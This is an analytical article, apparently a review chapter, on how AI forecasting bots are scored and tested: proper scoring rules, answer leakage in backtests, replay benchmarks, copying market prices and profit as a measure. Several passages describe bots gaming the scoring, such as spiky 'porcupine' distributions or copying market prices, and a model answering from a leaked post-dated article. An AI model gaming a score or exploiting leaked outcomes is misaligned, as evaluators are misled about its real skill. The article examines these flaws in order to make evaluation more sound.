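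A skill score, as meteorologists call it, is the gain over a reference forecast divided by the largest possible gain. Opus's skill score on the later questions is about 10%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when built from a proper score, though for the Brier score the advantage from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent questions. Tournament organizers have other ways to adjust for difficulty, including peer scores.

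### Scoring a whole distribution

Wilson and Bash, who work at Metaculus, report that its bot tournament added numeric and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025. For multiple choice, the log score is still the logarithm of the probability given to the correct option. It has to change for numeric questions because the forecast is a smooth curve, which gives any exact value, such as $4.103 for a gallon of gasoline, a probability of zero. Metaculus instead uses the logarithm of the curve's height at the outcome.

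Suppose the gasoline question had allowed answers from $3 to $5, and a flat curve over that range had a height of 1. A bot that spread its probability evenly between $4.00 and $4.20 would have a height of 10 at the outcome and a log score of about +2.3. A bot that chose $4.20 to $4.40 would have a height of zero at the outcome and a score of minus infinity. To prevent this, Metaculus adds a flat layer of 0.01 to every curve, which raises the score to about −4.6. Metaculus also caps the height at about 35, which limits the gain from a very narrow guess. If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question about whether that would happen.

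A bot that chose $4.80 to $5.00 would also score −4.6, although it missed by much more. Gneiting and Raftery discuss an alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, which takes distance into account. For every possible price, it computes the Brier score for the forecast's probability that the actual price would be at or below that price, then adds up the results. The score is in the units of the question, and lower is better. The three bots would score about 2, 16 and 76 cents. For a forecast consisting of a single number, the score is the size of the error.

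Metaculus' software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range. This prevents extremely large penalties, but Metaculus acknowledges that bots are therefore not penalized for their worst numeric forecasts. Some of its own bots had forecasts rejected for this reason, especially those using weaker models.

Scoring the height of a curve also creates the loophole that bot makers found in the question about Airbus deliveries. Airbus cannot deliver 60.5 aircraft, so any probability between whole numbers is wasted. If a bot squeezes the probability for each whole number into half the space, the curve is twice as high at every possible outcome. That adds 0.69 to the log score, as much as moving from 50% to 100% on the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. Metaculus calls the resulting curve a "porcupine distribution" because of its spikes. The ceiling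 on height limits the gain for forecasts that are already narrow.

The log score worked as designed here, because a curve with spikes on whole numbers better describes a count of aircraft. But a bot can add those spikes without any information about how many aircraft will be delivered. Gneiting and Raftery reported the same problem in a 2005 machine-learning contest. They noted that organizers could avoid it by using a score based on cumulative probabilities, such as the continuous ranked probability score, or by allowing only the values that can occur.

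Metaculus took the second course, with a discrete format for questions with up to about 200 possible outcomes. The Airbus question had 152 outcomes, every whole number from 0 to 150 plus "more than 150". The score then depends on the total probability given to each number, so a forecaster gains nothing by making a spike narrower.

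## How tests on past events leak their answers

All of these scores assume that the forecaster did not already know the outcome. In a backtest the outcome is already public, so researchers have to prevent the system from seeing anything published after a chosen date.

Developers accept this difficulty because a backtest gives results at once. To test whether ten forecasts per question are better than five, a bot maker can try both on several hundred settled questions in an afternoon, while a live comparison might take a season. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting bots, used a backtest to measure the effect of retraining the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model's average score on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025 rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where an uninformed forecast earns zero. Developers can also train models on past questions. Another company, Lightning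 Rod, trained its Foresight-32B model this way, and the model later reached first place for sports on Prophet Arena, a live test.

A developer comparing two versions of a bot can tolerate some leakage if it helps both versions equally. Often it helps one more than the other, because a version that searches more will also find more leaks. Leakage distorts comparisons with people even more, because the human forecasts in a backtest usually date from before the event, so any leakage helps only the bot.

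### What the model already knows

Backtests rely on the training cutoff to prevent contamination. But developers publish cutoffs to warn users that answers may be out of date, and Paleka and colleagues point out that a cutoff doesn't guarantee the model knows nothing later. They tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When the researchers added an instruction giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November. This suggests that the model had information from after its stated cutoff, but it may have guessed the date, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October.

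The text that a company places before every conversation can also leak answers. In the instructions for its Claude app, Anthropic reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. A backtest run through that app would have been worthless for questions about who would win the 2024 presidential election, because the model had been given the answer.

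A model's release date is a safer limit because its weights cannot contain anything that happened later, but using it leaves few questions. Companies have been shortening the gap between cutoff and release, and they replace their models within months. A backtest of a new model can therefore cover only a short period and events that settled quickly, and success on those may not carry over to longer horizons.

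Some researchers have tried to get around the cutoff by telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) describes a test of this method on nine models and 470 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. The prompt told each model to use only knowledge from before a date that preceded every settlement. If the instruction worked, a model would do no better on questions settled before its real cutoff than on those settled afterwards, but a 52% gap in the Brier score remained. Differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap, since the two groups contain different questions. Still, one would expect this result if a model can avoid mentioning an outcome but the outcome still affects how it weighs arguments.

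Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, estimate how much contamination can inflate a score. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus only past share prices and asked whether prices would rise, fall or stay about the same. The models could have learned the answers in training for one test period, January 2023 to June 2024, but not for the other, October 2025 to April 2026. Gemini was right about the next day's direction 66.9% of the time in the earlier period and 37.3% in the later one, where random guessing would get 33.3%. Claude's accuracy fell less, from 44.7% to 37.8%.

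Accuracy was 147% higher in the earlier period, averaged over both models and all versions of the task, but two extreme results raise that average. In one, Claude's accuracy on six-month changes sorted into five categories was 68.4% in the earlier period and 7.9% in the later one. The median increase was about 99%. Even that may overstate the effect of memory, because American shares rose strongly during much of the earlier period, and a model that habitually answered "up" would have scored well, especially over several months. Gemini's next-day results are harder to explain that way, since prices fall on many days even in a rising market.

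### Searches that reach past the date

Most bots also search the news, which creates a second problem. To reproduce what a bot could have found on a past date, researchers usually run today's search engine with a filter for pages published before that date. The filter depends on dates that are often wrong. Publishers may rewrite a page and keep the original date, or show an old article beside current headlines and comments. Sometimes the search engine has no record of when a page first appeared. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organization that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, limiting results to January through September of that year. One result, supposedly from 14 January, highlighted the prize.

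Databases can also leak later information. The energy company Enron drastically restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many financial databases no longer hold the original figures. A model asked to forecast from these databases as if it were 2000 would be using figures that no investor had at the time.

In one example, Tan and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Opus to forecast, as of 17 June 2025, whether Japan's prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, would be the answer to a Polymarket question about the first leader to leave power in 2025. Several other leaders had already left by then, so a well-informed forecaster would have had good reason to say no. But one of the collected news items, labeled 13 June, reported that the market had settled on Ishiba after his resignation in September. Claude noticed the contradiction, supposed that the market must have had unusual rules, and answered 92%.

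Tan and colleagues measured how often this happens by having 47 specialists in fields such as finance and meteorology check 500 items collected by an automated search. Of these, 43 (8.6%) contained information from after their supposed date. The researchers then added two AI fact-checkers and kept an item only if both judged it true and agreed on when it became public. That reduced the leaks to eight (1.6%), five of which were off by only a day.

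Even if fact-checkers remove the pages that mention a later event, that event can still affect how a search engine ranks the remaining pages. Search engines rank pages from 2018 using today's software and today's information about which pages matter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology was prominent, although it became world-famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022 brought up conflict in the Middle East, although the Hamas attack on Israel did not happen until 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit did not bring up the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that date.

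Each page in such a list may be old, but a forecaster can still infer from the selection that something involving a virology institute or the Middle East is going to matter. Paleka and colleagues offer these searches as examples and do not estimate how much the effect improves scores. One remedy is a search method that only counts matching words, or one built before the events in question, but both are likely to find worse evidence.

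### The same searches before and after settlement

Tao and colleagues could measure search leakage directly because they had recorded their searches while the questions were still open. They sampled 60 settled questions from their September 2026 batch, 44 on sports and culture and 16 on other subjects. For each question, they found the last set of results recorded before the event and repeated two of the searches that produced it, one for the latest news and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen. They ran each search once without a date filter and once with the search company's date filter set to the original date.

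A language model that knew the outcomes marked every result containing later information, regardless of the page's date. It also judged whether the leaked results for each question together came close to stating the answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast the questions from the live results and from the filtered ones.

| Search results | Answer all but stated, no filter | Answer all but stated, date filter on | Gemini's Brier score with live or filtered results |
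|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded live | 10% of questions | – | 0.224 |
| Tavily, after settlement | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, after settlement | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, after settlement | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Parallel, after settlement | 90% | no suitable filter | – |

A forecaster who put about 53% on the right answer every time would get a Brier score of 0.224. Putting about 72% on it would give 0.080, which is also far better than the 0.176 for market prices across the whole batch. The improvements were statistically significant with Tavily and Exa but not with Serper, which returns Google's results. The leaks improved the model's scores even though Tao and colleagues' standard prompt tells it not to use any knowledge of later events, "including the outcome".

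The filters failed in different ways. Exa gives no date for 61% of its results, and its filter lets all of those through. Of the pages Serper's filter returned, 12% had dates after the limit. Tavily attaches no dates to its results, so nobody can check what its filter does. Parallel's filter can only exclude pages from before a date, but a backtest needs to exclude pages from after it.

Stricter filtering would not solve the problem. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues recorded live had a publication date, so dropping undated pages would discard most of the evidence a forecaster could have used. It would also miss some leaks, because sports sites, for instance, often replace a match preview with the final score at the same address.

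The judge also flagged 10% of the live results as leaks. Some were false alarms, such as an article about an earlier game. In others, the answer was effectively public before the deadline, as when a film's or album's review score had already passed the threshold in the question. The high share of sports questions probably made the leakage worse than it would be for a topic like diplomacy, since final scores appear on many websites within minutes. El Lahib and colleagues reported leakage through date-filtered searches in an earlier case study, which they presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

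### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest can give away an answer even if the model has no information about later events and does not search for any. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher could know the answer in 2025 only if it was No. Paleka and colleagues, who give this example, compare the forecaster to someone questioned by a time traveler. If a visitor from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and can already grade the answer, it must be Yes, because a No could not be confirmed until 2040.

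Questions with a distant deadline often leak their answers when a backtest includes only settled questions. Halawi and colleagues' backtest, whose questions had all been settled by January 2024, included the question of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a Yes could have settled that question so early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset required no forecasting for this reason. In PROPHET, a dataset from 2025, the figure was at least 10%.

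Questions written from news reports after the event can give away even more. One question in a dataset that Hui Dai and colleagues built from daily news is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The detail suggests that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are this specific, though they acknowledge that the judgment is subjective.

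Paleka and colleagues also measured how much a forecaster could gain from the wording of questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions in a dataset and tested it on the later ones without access to news, so it could not have known anything about the events. On Dai and colleagues' four-option questions, it was right up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt that dataset with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still scored 55%. On yes-or-no questions that people wrote before the event, where guessing gets 50%, it scored only 55% for Metaculus and 59% for Manifold, a play-money prediction market.

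Writing questions after the fact also leaves some out. If a company closes early in 2025, newspapers stop writing about it, and a program that generates questions from later news is unlikely to produce one about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked that question, and the correct answer would have been zero. Backtests built this way contain too few of the failures that forecasters are supposed to anticipate.

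Researchers can avoid the Queen Elizabeth problem by including a question only once every possible answer could have been confirmed. That rule excludes many questions about the recent past, which researchers need for testing a new model because the events must come after its training cutoff.

### Two claims of parity with people

In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released the paper *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. They backtested a bot on 177 Metaculus questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Before the researchers corrected the bot's calibration, its score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. They did not apply the same correction to the crowd.

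The remaining margin was so small that leakage could easily have produced it. If the bot had been as accurate as the crowd on average, finding the answers to three or four of the 177 questions would have been enough to put it 0.0018 ahead. Phan and colleagues used a program to discard articles that obviously contained later information, but according to Paleka and colleagues, some leaks get past such a program, and even a successful removal can distort the test. When an updated article is removed, the forecaster also never sees the original version. That version may have pointed to the wrong answer, so its absence spares the forecaster a mistake that people at the time might have made.

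That September, Halawi reported that the result did not hold up on a different set of questions, and he questioned the model's training cutoff. Researchers at FutureSearch also published a critique of the result and of other papers from that year. Nobody has shown that leakage explains the whole result. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that the flaws they describe would lower the scores in such papers, but they argue that a backtest with these flaws cannot establish that a machine forecasts as well as people.

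*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a bot of the same name, took more care. On two rounds of ForecastBench that had already been settled, the bot had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters' median forecast had 0.111. The report estimates that 1.65% of the bot's search results contained leaks, but the share of questions affected could be larger because a bot reads many results for each question. If leaks were spread at random and the bot read 15 results per question, it would encounter at least one leak on about 22% of the questions. Real leaks tend to cluster on particular questions, and many reveal little, so the true exposure was probably lower. But learning the answers to about 3% of the questions would have been enough to produce the bot's 0.003 lead.

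The developers also used a language model to look for foreknowledge. They gave it very confident forecasts that turned out to be correct, along with the bot's reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning mentioned the actual outcome or described later events in the past tense. This check would catch a case like the Ishiba forecast, but it would miss a leak that moved a forecast from 50% to 75%. It also can't detect knowledge that influenced the number without appearing in the text.

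The same report includes a small live test. Between 15 and 26 August 2025, the bot forecast on 64 open prediction-market questions and scored 0.1002. The developers concluded that 64 questions were too few to distinguish its performance from the market consensus, and no superforecasters took part. The bot may be very good, but the live test doesn't confirm the claim that it matches superforecasters.

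### Recording the evidence and replaying it later

Several groups have built tests that fall between live tests and backtests. They save the news available on successive dates and later show it to a model in date order. Developers can then compare models on identical evidence and score them immediately.

Tao and colleagues' ForecastGym records its evidence live. Every two days while a question is open, a language model writes up to four searches, one each for the source that will settle the question, the latest news, the frequency of similar events, and reasons to doubt the likely outcome. The system sends them to all four search companies, runs up to two follow-up searches where a company's results leave something out, and stores every result with the time it arrived. If it misses a collection, it records the gap and does not fill it later. Collection stops at the question's deadline, the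 start of the event or the settlement, whichever comes first. The first batch contains about 131,000 results, and the searches cost about $130.

The search results were retrieved before the event, so misdated pages and hindsight rankings can't leak the outcome. During replay, the system also hides pages dated after the simulated day and pages that show the question's market price. Using identical evidence lets researchers change one part of a forecaster at a time. Gemini's Brier score varied by up to 0.043 depending on which company's search results it used, while the four main models differed by only 0.027 when they all used Tavily's. Someone comparing bots that use different search companies could easily mistake the effect of the search for the effect of the model.

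ForecastGym's recordings do not prevent contamination through training, so Tao and colleagues rank only models released before a batch opened. As a check, they made an exception for GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out on 29 September 2026, after the events had taken place. They asked it to forecast without any evidence, and it scored 0.266, in the same range as the older models, so there was no sign that its training data included the answers. Future models may be trained on the answers, and each batch will then be as unreliable as any other fixed benchmark. Researchers also cannot use a recording to test a bot that would have run different searches.

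*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the evidence after the events, which allows far more questions. It combines 1,568 settled Polymarket events with 18.8 million news articles from a public web crawl. A model can search and read only articles dated on or before the simulated day. The search ranks articles with a language model from 2025, so the ranking cannot reflect anything that happened during the evaluation period of March to May 2026.

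The article dates are a weaker point. Ye and colleagues use the publication date in the page's code for 58.6% of the articles, the date of the last change for 28.3%, and the time of the crawl for the remaining 13.1%. An article could still leak an outcome if its publisher updated it without changing the dates. To guard against this, Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 read the 15 most relevant articles for each event and dropped any event for which it found a leak. But the models in the test can make up to 400 tool calls for a single forecast, so they may well read articles that Claude never checked.

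Forecast-Dojo also selects its events with hindsight. Ye and colleagues removed events as too easy if the market had given the correct outcome an average probability of roughly 95% or more. An event whose favorite traded at 97% most of the time was therefore dropped if the favorite won, but could stay in if it lost. This leaves a higher share of surprises in the test than in the real world, which makes rightly confident forecasters look overconfident.

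Contamination is also possible. Ye and colleagues accepted models with stated training cutoffs before March 2026, even those released later. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has a January cutoff but came out in May. GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff is in mid-February, two weeks before the first evaluation events. It did best of the twelve models when forecasting without tools, scoring 0.650 against the runner-up's 0.698 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2. Its lead might reflect greater skill, fresher background knowledge or traces of the outcomes in its training data, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

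Two other replay tests depend on material assembled for past dates. Bench to the Future, which FutureSearch released in 2025, keeps frozen copies of web pages for each question, so their content cannot change. According to Tao and colleagues, however, it uses live Google searches to choose among the stored pages, so later events could affect the rankings. FutureSim, released by Shashwat Goel and colleagues in 2026, plays back a stream of news and lets a model control when to search, what to keep in memory and when to move on to the next day. The news was compiled afterwards, so the test still relies on the articles' dates. In both tests, a model trained after the events could have learned the answers in training.

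### What a live test guarantees

A live test prevents all of these leaks because the outcome does not exist yet, so nobody can train on it, search for it or use it to select questions. The drawback is a long wait for results. A bot may still copy other people's forecasts, and the protection against leaks depends on how the organizers run the test.

Organizers first need a reliable record of when each forecast was made. A developer who publishes a list of correct predictions after the event might have changed them or left out the failures. Organizers can prevent both by collecting the forecasts themselves, storing the time of each one, as the World Cup test did, and counting every question they asked.

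The outcome must also be undetermined, or at least not public, when the forecast arrives. The number of aircraft that Airbus delivered in March is fixed by 1 April, but the company may not publish it for several days. A question asked in between can still test how well a bot estimates an unknown figure, if the number hasn't leaked, but it no longer tests prediction of a future event. Forecasts submitted after publication test only search. An end-of-day deadline, like the one FutureX stated in August 2026, risks letting in such forecasts.

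Finally, the organizers have to know which system made each forecast. During a season, a company can revise the instructions around a model, and a bot maker can switch to a newer model or fix an error. Such changes do not leak the answers to open questions, but the season average then combines the scores of several systems under one name. Organizers can forbid changes during the season, or log every change and score the versions separately. The log also matters if anyone later reruns the bot on the same questions, because the old name may now refer to a newer model, and its training data may include the results.

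## Market prices and crowd forecasts: rivals that can be copied

Bots in live tests can still copy a market price, and those that do will probably score well without doing any forecasting.

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market, and the newspaper took this as a sign that it lacked the judgment to spot the market's mistakes. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) cites a summary by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, which says the system had reported relying on market trackers. If so, the tie shows little more than that the system read those trackers correctly.

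### What a tie with the market can mean

Suppose two bots have the same Brier score as the market. One copies the price, while the other works from the news and often disagrees with the price, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Anyone who can already see the price gains nothing from the first bot but can improve on the price by averaging it with the second bot's forecasts. If the bot's forecast gets weight w and the price gets the rest, then

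Brier score of the blend = wA + (1−w)M − w(1−w)D,

where A is the bot's Brier score, M is the market's, and D is the average squared difference between their probabilities. For the copier, D is zero, so blending changes nothing. If the second bot and the market both score 0.18 and typically differ by 20 percentage points, D is 0.04 and an equal blend scores 0.17.

The formula also shows that a bot that loses to the market can still be useful, because giving it a small weight improves on the price whenever D is larger than A − M, the amount by which the bot trails. *AIA Forecaster* reports such a case. Its bot did worse than the consensus on a set of heavily traded markets, but a combination of the two did better than the consensus alone. This result is better evidence of independent skill than a tie with the consensus would have been.

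### Hiding the price or giving it to everyone

Tournament organizers can hide forecasts they commission, as Metaculus does with its professionals' forecasts, but a bot that searches the web can find public market prices. Blocking the market's own site doesn't prevent this, because news articles quote the odds. Organizers can ask questions that no market covers, but then they have no price to compare the bots with.

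If the organizers control everything the bot reads, they can remove the market prices. Tao and colleagues did this in ForecastGym, their collection of search results recorded while questions were open. They withheld the 6.5% of results that showed the question's own market price. The rule covers only that price, so if a question was about a football match, a bookmaker's odds on the match could still have reached the models.

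ForecastBench does the opposite and includes each market question's price in the prompt. The price is from the day the organizers built the question set, ten days before forecasts are due. To score a forecast in the main ranking, they subtract the market's Brier score on that question from the forecaster's. Copying the market should give a score of exactly zero. A forecaster who scores 0.06 when the market scores 0.09 gets −0.03, and a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

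How well a forecaster does by copying the market depends on which price it copies, because the organizers subtract the score of the price on the due date, not the older one in the prompt. Dominus compared the two prices on 3,175 settled questions and found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the newer one. A bot that repeats the price in its prompt therefore scores 0.0076 worse than the newer price, and a bot that looks up the latest price can close that gap without using any judgment.

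### The Copier Line analysis

Dominus is a pseudonym, so readers can't check the writer's credentials or interests, but they can check the calculations because ForecastBench publishes its data and scoring code and Dominus links to the analysis code. The analysis appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 August 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier confirmed the reasons for ForecastBench's scoring rule when Dominus asked, but neither it nor Good Judgment appears to have published a reply.

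The analysis covers 527 entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random samples of its questions, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average difference from the market to see how much it depended on the particular questions. Some entries will look better or worse than the market by luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

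Two came close: a system from the developer Cassi, which was ahead of the market by 0.0220 (uncorrected p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median, which was ahead by 0.0173 (uncorrected p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve a test without the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench included from the start as its human standard, although their result rests on 57 questions from a single day in July 2024. The argument is less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* highlighted Cassi's market result because it ranked above the superforecasters', so the choice already depended on the scores that Dominus then tested.

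The headline claim that 442 forecasters scored worse than the price they were handed has a bigger problem. The test compares them with the price on the due date, which was ten days newer, so an entry that copied the price in its prompt could have landed among the 442. Dominus also compares the 273 leaderboard entries with the older price, though without significance tests, and finds that 204 of them (75%) scored no better than it. Against the newer price, the share was 88%. It is also unclear whether the 527 entries include ForecastBench's own runs in which the models saw no price. The analysis supports the conclusion that most entries add nothing to the market price, but probably fewer than 442 did worse than the price they saw.

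Another part of the analysis avoids this problem. ForecastBench runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus reports the results on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.235, 0.102 and 0.085. On average, then, the models' adjustments to the price made it less accurate. The institute considers these models handicapped because they lack the tools and scaffolds of the outside entries, so the result may not hold for better-equipped bots.

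Many entries stay very close to the market price. Of 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, and nine were above 0.99. In one anonymous entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. This suggests copying, but a competent independent forecaster would often give nearly the same answer as the market on half of the benchmark's market questions, where the price was within five points of 0% or 100%. The superforecasters could also see the price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

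### Models and markets on the same evidence

ForecastGym shows how well models forecast without access to market prices. Tao and colleagues gave four models the same search results from Tavily and compared each model's last forecast before an event with the market price at that time.

| Forecaster | Brier score with search results | Brier score without them | Share on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
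| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 | 60% |
| Market price | 0.176 | – | 72% |

Every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50% when it had no search results. With search results, the best three were about as accurate as the market's opening prices. Market prices became more accurate as the events approached, while the models' scores stayed about the same.

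Stronger bots might have done better. Each model answered in a single step from search extracts and couldn't run its own searches or open a page. Tao and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash for most of the additional tests, partly because of its low cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.208, which was not distinguishable from the top three.

Combining the models with the market did not help either. An equal blend of the price and the average of the four models scored 0.189, and a blend with 80% of the weight on the price scored 0.179, both worse than the price alone. Based on these scores, D, the average squared difference between the models' average and the price, was about 0.034. The models' average scored 0.043 worse than the price, a gap larger than D, so no positive weight on it would have improved on the price.

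The four models' average forecast was about as well calibrated as the market, and its probabilities were just as spread out. But its discrimination, the ability to separate events that happened from events that didn't, was only about half as good. A gap between two of its forecasts, such as 80% for one event and 20% for another, was much less informative than the same gap in market prices.

To find out why, Tao and colleagues examined the 111 occasions, on 49 questions, when the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. They told Gemini the outcomes and had it look for a fact that would have improved each forecast, then check whether the search results contained it. Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never received as to information they had misread. Often another search company had returned the missing fact, or no search had been run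 for it.

Some models did misread evidence. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three put the chance at 43% to 60%, when the market probability was 6%. In other cases, ordinary web pages lacked the useful information. All four search companies returned forecasts that a new album would sell at most 46,000 units in its first week. The market probability that it would sell more than 50,000 was 99%, and it sold 61,000. Traders had presumably seen sales or streaming data.

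The threefold figure is only a rough guide. A judge who knows the outcome can usually find some fact that pointed to it, even one that no forecaster would have known to look for. Some of the forecasts Gemini judged were also its own.

A separate comparison supports the idea that search matters. Tao and colleagues gave Gemini search results from four companies in turn. Its Brier score was 0.212 with Parallel, 0.213 with Exa, 0.218 with Tavily and 0.255 with Serper. These scores vary more than those of the four models, but in both comparisons one poor performer accounts for most of the range. The search companies differ by 0.006 without Serper, and the models differ by 0.003 without Claude Sonnet 5. Claude's weakness also depended partly on the search results, since in a simpler version of the test it improved significantly with Exa's results and came close to the other models.

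*AI forecasting in 2026* summarizes earlier search comparisons, which found no clear winner. Those comparisons are compatible with this result if most good search services are about equally useful and a bot loses accuracy mainly when it relies on a bad one.

### Profit as a score

A bot that knows something the market doesn't should be able to make money from it, while one that copies the market price has no reason to trade and so can't profit. Profit therefore seems a natural way to tell them apart, though it measures something different from accuracy.

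A contract that costs c and pays $1 if an event happens earns an average of q/c − 1 per dollar spent, where q is the event's true chance. The bot's own probability affects only whether it buys and which side it takes. Suppose the price is 60 cents, the true chance is 65% and the bot says 90%. Its forecast is five times as far from the truth as the market's, yet buying the contract earns about 8% on average before fees. A bot that says 62% forecasts better than the market but might not trade, because the gain it expects is too small to cover the trading costs.

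Tao and colleagues simulated two trading rules, counting Kalshi's fee and half the gap between buying and selling prices as costs. Under the first rule, the program bought $1 of whichever side a model favored whenever the model and the market differed by more than five points. If it sold two days later, at the next collection, it lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar, depending on the model, and the loss was statistically significant for three of the four models. Prices tended to move further away from the models' forecasts, which suggests that the traders were usually right when they disagreed with the models. Holding the contracts until settlement reduced the losses to between 4 and 6 cents, but these estimates were so uncertain that the data were also consistent with a profit of nearly 20 cents.

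In the other test, Gemini saw the prices and chose its own trades. It lost about 5 cents per dollar, though the interval again included substantial profits. Seeing the price improved its Brier score by 0.018, but its forecasts moved only about halfway to the market price, and its score was still 0.010 worse than the market's. Like ForecastBench's basic models, it would have scored better by submitting the price unchanged.

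Profit is an even noisier measure when bots bet on unlikely events. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes Prophet Arena, the university's live test, which gathers news and market data on each event. Prophet Arena scores models by Brier score and by average return, the profit of a bettor who trusts the model's probabilities and doesn't mind risk. In one football match, the market gave Toronto FC an 11% chance of winning and OpenAI's o3-mini gave it 30%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake, according to eWeek's *Can AI Predict the Future?*.

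One match can't show whether 11% or 30% was the better forecast, and even 50 such bets wouldn't be enough. If the market's 11% is right every time, a bettor will break even on average before fees, but luck will typically move the result by about 40% of the money staked. A bettor who only maximizes expected profit will also seek out bets on unlikely events. If a model gives 4% to an event priced at 1 cent, the expected payout by the model's estimate is four times the stake. If it gives 80% to an event priced at 60 cents, the expected payout is only a third more than the stake. Small errors on very unlikely events can therefore decide the ranking, so Tao and colleagues excluded contracts under 5 cents.

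Real profits would be more impressive than simulated ones, but no one has published an audit of the largest claims. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, doubling the money about every two weeks. FutureSearch told him it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Alexander believes both claims. But founders whose bots lost money have little reason to tell a journalist or blogger, so even true reports like these make the field look more successful than it is.

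The Kalshi profit, if it was real, may also have come more from checking many markets than from better forecasts. Alexander points out that a person might take hours to find one mispriced contract, while a bot can check and bet on hundreds of markets a week. Many of those may be small markets that no skilled trader had bothered with. The founder did not expect to repeat the result, because he thought his AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi.

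People can also profit without good judgment, by trading on inside information or tampering with the measurement that settles a bet. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) mentions suspected insider trading on military operations and manipulated temperature readings.

### How good the market is

In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published a study in PNAS of 1,014,122 settled contracts and questions. The data span ten years and come from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in full in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. The same broad pattern appeared on all four platforms, including Manifold and Metaculus, where no real money is at stake. This fits Servan-Schreiber's conclusion, from an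 experiment he ran more than 20 years ago, that prediction markets can work without real money.

According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), market forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Later gains in accuracy came mainly from discrimination, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. A bot that forecasts a question early therefore competes against a less accurate market than one that forecasts the day before the event, even though the market is well calibrated both times.

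The study also found that the platforms consistently overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of those involving elections. A bot could exploit such a pattern by forecasting slightly below the market price on every question about military conflict, without knowing anything about the conflicts. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an overall average. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analyzed 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that calibration varied with the subject, the time left and, on Kalshi, the size of the trade.

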